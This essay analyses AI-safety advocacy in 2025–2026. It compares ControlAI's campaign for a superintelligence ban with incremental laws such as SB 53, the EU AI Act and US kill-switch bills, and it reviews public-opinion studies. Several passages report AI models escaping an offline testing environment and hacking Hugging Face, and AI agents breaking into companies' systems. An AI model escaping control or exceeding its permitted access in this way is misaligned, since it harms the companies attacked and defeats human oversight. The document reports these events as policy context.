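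Clement-Jones did so in early September. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he called the power a last resort for halting a runaway system, and that ControlAI backed his amendment as well. The government rejected the idea within days. It argued, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little good if the model remained available elsewhere. That objection is reasonable if the model runs abroad, but much weaker if a system in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals.

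In October the government proposed its own new clause for the same bill. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what seems to be the same clause more narrowly, as a way to find out how AI causes cyber security incidents and stop them from happening again.

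ControlAI had backed a shutdown power in this bill seven months earlier, so it may deserve some credit. The sequence also fits the theory that a drastic demand makes a milder one look sensible. But AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, and the clause addresses exactly that problem. The government would probably have wanted powers to investigate such attacks even without the shutdown proposal.

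### A bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI also drafted a complete bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. It would ban developing, deploying and operating superintelligence in Britain. It would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

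The bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, which avoids arguments about what intelligence is. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage British security by neutralising, evading or displacing the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. However, nobody could be sure that a system met this definition until someone had built it.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, therefore restricts the steps that might lead to such a system:

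- Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and show it to the government on request.
- Developers would have to take precautions against noticeably improving an AI's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies without meaningful human control.
- Anyone who deliberately tried to automate AI research to a substantial extent would commit a crime.

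People who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the courts would have to order the models involved destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research. Intending to benefit people or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

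This is far stricter than the statement 125 lawmakers had signed. A lawmaker who wants binding regulation of powerful AI might reasonably object to life imprisonment for automating research, which leading AI companies are openly trying to do. The signatures are therefore a poor guide to how many votes the bill would get.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Bills introduced this way compete for time on a few Fridays, and those low on the list often get no debate. If time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by objecting. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but hoped it would force the government to confront the threat.

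Even passing one House achieves little without the government's help. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill on AI regulation in November 2023. It completed its stages in the Lords in May 2024 but never reached the Commons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*.

The government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. Ministers said a ban was not the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The October clause may be one of these measures.

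Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue an international agreement. Stan lists 15 former ministers among them, along with Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. The signatories came from several parties, including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

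The letter is better evidence for the direct approach than the 125 signatures, because it explicitly asked for a ban, which the government had already refused. If all 70 people who signed it had previously signed the statement, about three quarters of the statement's Westminster signatories would have gone on to ask for a ban. Some of the 70 were probably new, so the true share is likely lower. The letter also followed a summer of alarming AI incidents, which may have persuaded some people whom ControlAI's briefings had not.

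Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would get little further than that. Press coverage gives no sign that MPs debated or voted on it that day. At the end of November, Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists guardrails such as independent checks on developers and does not include a ban.

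### Canada, Germany and the United States

By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. Its one employee in Canada had met about 100 in nine months, a faster pace than the British team's. ControlAI says this work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Leahy, the head of MIRI and the AI professor David Krueger. Hearings don't change the law, but Lgonza mentions a new Canadian campaign for a prohibition.

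ControlAI also has one employee in Germany. According to Andrea's report, the number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany together rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. The report doesn't include how many of the German lawmakers later supported anything publicly, so there is no German result to compare with the British signatures.

With the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time staff, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. It hopes that 18 people could reach every member of Congress within three to six months. At the same rate per person, 18 people could brief the staff of all 535 members in about four months, but in six months they would meet only about 180 members in person, or a third of Congress. They might do better as the subject becomes more prominent, or worse once they have met the members who are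 easiest to reach.

ControlAI also says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking American politicians to support a ban. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* does not connect the bill to ControlAI. The messages may have helped make politicians more receptive to the bill, but ControlAI should not get credit for it without evidence from the bill's sponsors or their staff.

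### Was the British campaign unusually fast?

Lgonza and a co-writer compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it one of the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The writers disclosed these ties and invited criticism. They chose successful campaigns for comparison, which makes the test harder for ControlAI.

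Three of the eight are hard to compare with a campaign for parliamentarians' signatures. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign gathered pledges from local councillors, Greenpeace gathered them from voters, and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counted members of parliamentary groups over 40 years. The table shows yearly rates for ControlAI and the other five, calculated from lgonza's figures.

| Campaign | What lawmakers supported | All supporters per year | MPs per year | MPs per year for each parliamentary worker |
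|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | 94 | about 35 | about 12 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on leaving the European Union | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters against climate policies | 17 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | 9 | 9 | 2–3 |

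ControlAI recruited supporters at the second-fastest rate, slightly ahead of the People's Pledge, if all supporters count equally. But more than 60 percent of ControlAI's signatories were peers or members of devolved legislatures, and MPs matter most for a ban because the Commons can bring down a government and usually gets its way against the Lords. The People's Pledge recruited MPs two and a half times as fast as ControlAI, which was level with Zero Hour. ControlAI also recruited fewer MPs per parliamentary worker than either campaign, although Zero Hour had help from tens of thousands of registered supporters.

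The People's Pledge had big advantages. A poll before its launch found that 61 percent of the public wanted a referendum, many MPs had opposed the European Union for years, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one serving legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. ControlAI's three people recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour did on a much more familiar subject, which is a good result for a team that small.

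Lgonza rates ControlAI's request as more demanding than that of the People's Pledge, which seems generous to ControlAI. ControlAI's signatories asked the government to keep its own promise. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum that the government opposed, and in October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for one. ControlAI's supporters have not yet faced a vote that required them to defy their party.

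Campaigns also tend to recruit fastest when they are new, because the most sympathetic people sign first. This makes ControlAI's average recruitment rate over its first 16 months look better than Zero Hour's over five and a half years or the Conservative Environment Network's over 15 years. Comparing the first 16 months of each campaign would be fairer.

One of lgonza's comparisons, that ControlAI reached about 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians and the Palestine campaign 6.8 percent of councillors, also appears to contain a mistake. The 8.9 percent is 125 divided by about 1,400, which is roughly the membership of Westminster alone. The calculation seems to include signatories from the devolved legislatures in the 125 but leave the other members of those legislatures out of the 1,400. For Westminster alone, the figure is about 6.6 percent. The Palestine campaign reached a similar share of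 councillors in two months, though councillors are probably easier to recruit and the war in Gaza was in the news.

### How much do the signatories care?

When Alfour cited 112 supporters in early 2026, one reader counted only 35 MPs among them and doubted that this was impressive. An early day motion dated 3 February (a statement that MPs can sign and that hardly ever leads to a debate) had attracted 33 MPs, which the reader took as a sign that plenty of MPs dislike AI. The reader then picked five of the 35 at random and searched for what they had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech about superintelligence, but for the other four the reader found either nothing or remarks about more immediate problems such as deepfakes and data centres. The reader doubted that any MP counted an AI takeover among their top five issues.

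Alfour replied that the essay was an argument that experts had been wrong to say politicians could not hear about extinction, not a report on ControlAI's effectiveness. Alfour also said the reader had overlooked more than 150 briefings and two Lords debates. The reader apologised for forgetting the debates, but noted that the House of Lords has little power and discusses five to ten subjects every working day. The reader also objected that Alfour's accusation that other organisations were avoiding the real work required evidence that ControlAI's methods were better.

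Dozens of MPs signed a text containing the word "extinction", so Alfour is right about the experts' prediction. But as the reader points out, the signatures don't show that ControlAI achieves more than an organisation that improves testing or advises officials. The head of CeSIA called the result impressive in the same discussion.

A sample of five MPs is too small to show how many signatories care about superintelligence. Finding one active MP among the five would not be surprising whether half of all signatories were active or only one in 20. Since then, Sobel has proposed a shutdown power, published articles about superintelligence and introduced a bill to ban it, so he may well count it among his main issues. Dozens more MPs asked for a ban by signing the September letter, which took far less effort than what Sobel did.

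### What would a fair test need?

ControlAI could settle some of these questions by publishing how many lawmakers it contacted, how many answered, and whether each signature came before a meeting, after one, or without one. People unconnected to any of the campaigns could rate how demanding each request was without knowing who made it. A Commons vote would also help, particularly if it showed how many of ControlAI's Labour supporters were willing to oppose their own government.

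Even then, nobody would know whether the briefings changed lawmakers' minds or only reached those who already agreed. A randomised trial would be the best test, but ControlAI could learn a good deal from existing records. It knows the date of every briefing, and *Hansard* records what every member says in Parliament. Researchers could count how often each lawmaker mentioned superintelligence in the six months before and after a briefing, and compare this with lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting but were still waiting for it. Both groups would have been willing to listen and would have seen the same news about AI, so if the briefed lawmakers began to speak about superintelligence sooner, the briefings would be the most likely reason.

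## What have smaller demands and quieter channels achieved?

Two years of work by ControlAI had produced no law by December 2026. Groups that ask for less can point to laws in California, New York and the European Union, and to a government institute in Britain. Their results deserve the same scrutiny as ControlAI's signatures, because a law may require little of companies and might have passed without the advocates who take credit for it.

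### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the 2023 public statement warning of extinction from AI. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train and cost over $100 million to train.

In August 2024 Wiener removed a proposed state regulator from his bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, partly at Anthropic's request. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Meta and Google still opposed it. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them,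 and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. Wiener revised a new bill, SB 53, to follow their report, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
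|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of mass harm is unreasonable | No such rule |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such rule |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
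| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest of them would pay at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for one violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the law. There is still a strong case that the advocates who sponsored both bills caused the law to pass. They supplied a legislator with drafts for two years, and California would probably have had no frontier AI law in 2025 without them. Their influence on the law's contents is less clear, because those follow the advice of the governor's advisers.

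### Ratchet or dilution?

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an offline testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, and that Wiener calls this a mistake. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report whenever a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of mass harm, so it would probably have covered the hack. This supports the charge that SB 53 was diluted, although a report within 72 hours would not have prevented the attack.

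What happened next supports the ratchet argument. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, the gap the hack had exposed (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, again with OpenAI's support (The Indian Express). The law doesn't require companies to hire auditors, but with it California returned to a subject that SB 53 had left out.

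Advocates of small steps had predicted that later laws would reuse the definitions in earlier ones, and other legislators also copied SB 53's design. A June 2026 federal draft used the same $500 million threshold and the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

But OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for a stricter law if AI models had not hacked a company. Having SB 53 to amend probably made the change quicker, though supporters of SB 1047 can reply that their bill would have set a stricter starting point.

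Enforcement has been slow. In September, the watchdog group The Midas Project said OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). That complaint was possible only because the law makes companies keep their published commitments. But when California sued OpenAI in November over the hack, the claims reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) were public nuisance and unfair business practices, which didn't depend on a special AI law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report written with one of Newsom's former advisers, argues that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

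### New York and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened, though without a veto. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after its sponsors agreed to replace most of the text with rules modelled on SB 53. The revision removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

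The European Union has gone furthest. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, but had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that lobbied to add them. ChatGPT's release then made the omission hard to defend. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral, but only managed to narrow the rules.

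Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, to test the models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. An official code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must examine. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Most of the leading companies signed, but Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market.

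The EU's retreat on AI regulation has left the duties on general-purpose models largely intact. In February 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI, and that November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. So quiet lobbying contributed to a law that can force a dangerous model off a large market. The Future of Life Institute can claim some credit for getting the subject included early, but European officials wanted to regulate AI before anyone lobbied them about catastrophe.

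### An institute without legal powers

Britain chose to build expertise before passing laws. In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, and study how to keep AI under control. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute can't block a release.

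People who prefer quiet channels often cite the institute as their best achievement, because insiders created it within months without a public campaign. But in April of that year its first head, the investor Ian Hogarth, had published an essay called "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, warning that such a system might destroy humanity. Sunak's government appointed him two months later. The extinction statement also came out while officials were setting up the taskforce. The institute is therefore evidence that technical advisers can build something useful inside government, but weak evidence that they gain by not mentioning extinction.

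### Three bills in Congress

The Frontier Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept overriding state AI laws, and that Trahan said she decided to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model seems to have influenced her more than any lobbying did. Researchers and civil society groups then helped improve the draft, according to a co-sponsor quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office.

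The sponsors introduced the safety rules as a separate bill on 23 July. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a developer's size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on its risks and tell the government about critical incidents, including a loss of control that hurts nobody.
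- Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge continually whether their safeguards were adequate.

The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the secretary found that the danger remained. The bill combines reporting, auditing and a power to halt, which advocates of small steps had expected to win one at a time. It is still far from what ControlAI wants. Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor who expected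 AI to cure most diseases could accept a considerable chance of disaster. The definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries and does not treat extinction separately.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the models, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after a serious incident. Companies that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not delay the order.

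*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face hack. However, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) may not cover that hack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the hack began in a test. A company could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could answer that the test ended when the models got out. The bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the hack. Lieu and Moran therefore had a bill ready when the hack drew attention to the issue, which fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

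The Kill Switch Act won endorsements from both camps, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for moderate regulation, and ControlAI. Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's US director, called it a great step but said more work was needed on "the risk of human extinction posed by superintelligent AI". The sponsors included ControlAI's name and Leahy's comment in their press release. If officials shunned moderate proposals because of their radical supporters, as Trevor Levin fears, the sponsors would have had good reason to leave ControlAI out.

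A third effort came from the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who had introduced a bill together in 2023. In 2026 they began to revise it with Ted Cruz, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Under the proposals described in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), developers would have to show that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also discussed letting the government block an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court. Senate leaders were therefore considering a duty of reasonable care, the core of SB 1047, two years after Newsom rejected that bill.

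None of the three had become law by December 2026. Bipartisan talks in the Senate stalled in late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Cruz said he hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the Frontier Act, which had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lieu had wanted the Kill Switch Act to pass within the year. All bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

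Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on reducing large-scale risks, points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House, if the 259 figure holds, and 11 more in the Senate. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and kill switches might attract those votes, but that rules strong enough to slow the AI race would not. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what a final bill should contain. Meanwhile, companies have signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who encourages them to police themselves.

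### Can a small federal law undo a stronger state law?

The ratchet argument assumes that advocates keep what they win. The US Congress can override state laws (preemption), and the technology industry has repeatedly asked it to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected.

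The Obernolte–Trahan draft offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. The Frontier Act narrowed the freeze to transparency, audits and incident reporting, but those are the areas the state laws cover. In California, the bill would replace the state's reporting duties with federal ones that are stronger in some respects but that the state could no longer tighten.

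Advocates who favour small laws mostly refused this bargain. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said that restricting the states would be "a generational mistake". In September the group and dozens of allies, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed, which would preserve the ratchet (ARI, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act along these lines, so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte.

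In Utah, even a modest request met strong opposition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill died. If the administration rejects even transparency rules, advocates have little reason to moderate their demands to win its support. But four months later Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, so the bill evidently did not cost him the support of Republican voters.

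### Advisers paid by donors

Working quietly inside government can also damage credibility. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Levin worked, was the main funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that the network was steering lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as discrimination. They also suspected that licensing rules would shield leading AI companies, some with ties to the foundation, from competition. One of Open Philanthropy's founders, for example, was married to Anthropic's president. Horizon denied pushing any particular policy.

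Two months later Bordelon reported that the research institute RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI. If the account is right, quiet advisers helped obtain the reporting requirement that Levin gives as an example of the ratchet. The requirement lasted only until Trump returned to office. Nobody had built public support for it, and few people outside the field noticed when it disappeared.

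None of this shows that the advisers did anything improper. Companies and other foundations also pay for congressional fellowships, and an adviser funded this way can be sincere and right. But because the funding was secret, or seemed to be, it was more newsworthy than the policy. ControlAI is less exposed to accusations of secrecy because it tells lawmakers at the first meeting what it fears.

Opponents also call safety laws regulatory capture, in which powerful companies shape regulation for their own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to do this. SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, is a poor example of capture because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers and mostly spare start-ups. The weakening of safety laws is a clearer example. Companies that failed to stop SB 53 helped remove its stricter provisions, and a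 single lenient federal standard would suit them better than several state laws that might become stricter.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group founded in 2023, openly lobbied Congress for strong regulation, telling staff that advanced AI might cause a global disaster. In April 2024 it published a model law that would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous systems and given the government emergency powers to stop them. The group closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

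Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, explained the failure in a series of essays that year, including *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*. Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and thought the ratio should be reversed. According to Green-Lowe, large donors preferred to fund research, so researchers kept producing policy ideas that nobody turned into bills or took to Congress. Green-Lowe considered this a mistake because lawmakers seldom look for papers, and a good proposal with no one to promote it has little chance against an industry with hundreds of lobbyists.

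Green-Lowe was defending an organisation that donors had declined to save, and they may have doubted that it was effective. American law also bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying, while letting them fund research freely. Some donors may have shared Levin's fear of poisoning the well. Whatever their reasons, few people in Washington were paid to make the open case in those years, so its lack of results before 2025 is weak evidence of how lawmakers would have responded to a larger effort.

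The group's history also complicates the case for the incremental approach. No member of Congress introduced its model law, which made large demands, but in 2026 the Frontier Act proposed similar measures, including an official with power over frontier developers, licences for their assessors and emergency orders to suspend models. The group's staff could not have known that AI models would hack real companies, but they had identified powers that members of both parties would want when that happened, about a year after the group ran out of money.

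### Comparing legal force

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What developers must do | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | No |
| RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Yes, within the EU market |
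| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary | No |
| Frontier Act | Not passed, under revision | Would add audits and outside assessment | Would allow temporary suspension |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | Would have to be able to shut models down | Would allow orders after an incident |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Unfinished draft | Would have to take reasonable care | Under discussion |
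| ControlAI's British campaign | Signatures, debates and Alex Sobel's bill | Nothing | No |

Advocates of smaller demands have clearly achieved more in binding law. Their laws already require companies to write safety plans, and companies that break them can face fines. Sobel's bill would impose much harsher penalties, but the government opposes it, so those penalties deter nobody. ControlAI can fairly reply that no American law now in force would stop a company from building superintelligence, and that the European law covers only models on the European market.

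The comparison also favours advocates of incremental laws because they started earlier and had far more money and staff. They had a legislator writing bills in California before ControlAI sent its first email to Parliament. They also chose places that were already inclined to regulate technology companies, California and the European Union, whereas ControlAI began in a country whose government was courting AI investment. In Congress, where both approaches faced the same president and the same lobbyists, neither had passed a law.

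## Does talk of extinction move the public?

Congress would have more reason to pass a safety law if many voters demanded one, so researchers and campaigners have begun testing which warnings about AI move people. People may believe that AI could cause human extinction but care more about rent or a child's school, and even those who care a great deal about extinction may never write to a politician, join a march or change their vote. Warnings of extinction make people more worried about catastrophe, but in most tests other warnings do more to make them act.

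### Believing

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran the largest experiments on belief, three online studies with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News, some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about biased decisions or lost jobs. The University of Zurich notes that participants were still much more concerned about these present problems than about catastrophe.

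In 2023 many critics complained that talk of extinction distracted people from the harm AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against such an effect among ordinary readers. Some critics also meant that legislators and donors would spend time and money on the wrong problem, which an experiment with headlines can't test.

A longer discussion might persuade people more than a headline does. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk and debate about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event gave a median risk estimate of 70 percent afterward, and that 96 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority. But people who attend a talk about extinction are probably more receptive than most. When researchers asked British adults to name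 the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, only about 9 percent mentioned AI, while climate change came up in 58 percent of the answers.

### Caring

The Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that existential risk came last among their concerns about AI, and Transformer adds that this held in every demographic group. People worried most about AI replacing human relationships, then about jobs. But in the same research, 70 percent wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, which is close to what people who fear superintelligence want.

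*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) gives psychological reasons for the low rank. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years, but most people guess far less. And they find it hard to connect extinction with anything in their own lives, whereas they can easily picture losing a job. The first reason is a problem for Alfour's view that people need no persuading, because some may change the subject precisely because they want to stay alive.

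Stories about individuals seem to help raise public concern about AI. Researchers had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories about large numbers of victims. Campaigners can tell the story of a teenager harmed by a chatbot, but extinction would kill eight billion people and has not happened, so they have no individual victim to describe.

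Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper seems to draw on Seismic's five-country survey too, so its conclusions are not fully independent of Seismic's.

Nearer harms don't always move people either. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told survey participants that AI might transform the economy at various dates between 2026 and 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets. Worry about jobs has since become common in Britain. In a King's College London study described in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, 57 percent of the public expected AI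 to cause widespread unemployment. But Menon and Zhang's result suggests that people can worry about losing work to AI without wanting new government action.

### Acting

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, the group that studied Just Stop Oil, published a randomised trial of what makes people act on AI. Its 3,467 British participants read about different harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. On the resulting mobilisation index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

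In its plan for the research, posted on the funding site Manifund, Social Change Lab proposed eight groups in each country, with messages about harms such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and existential risk. The researchers intended to record both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

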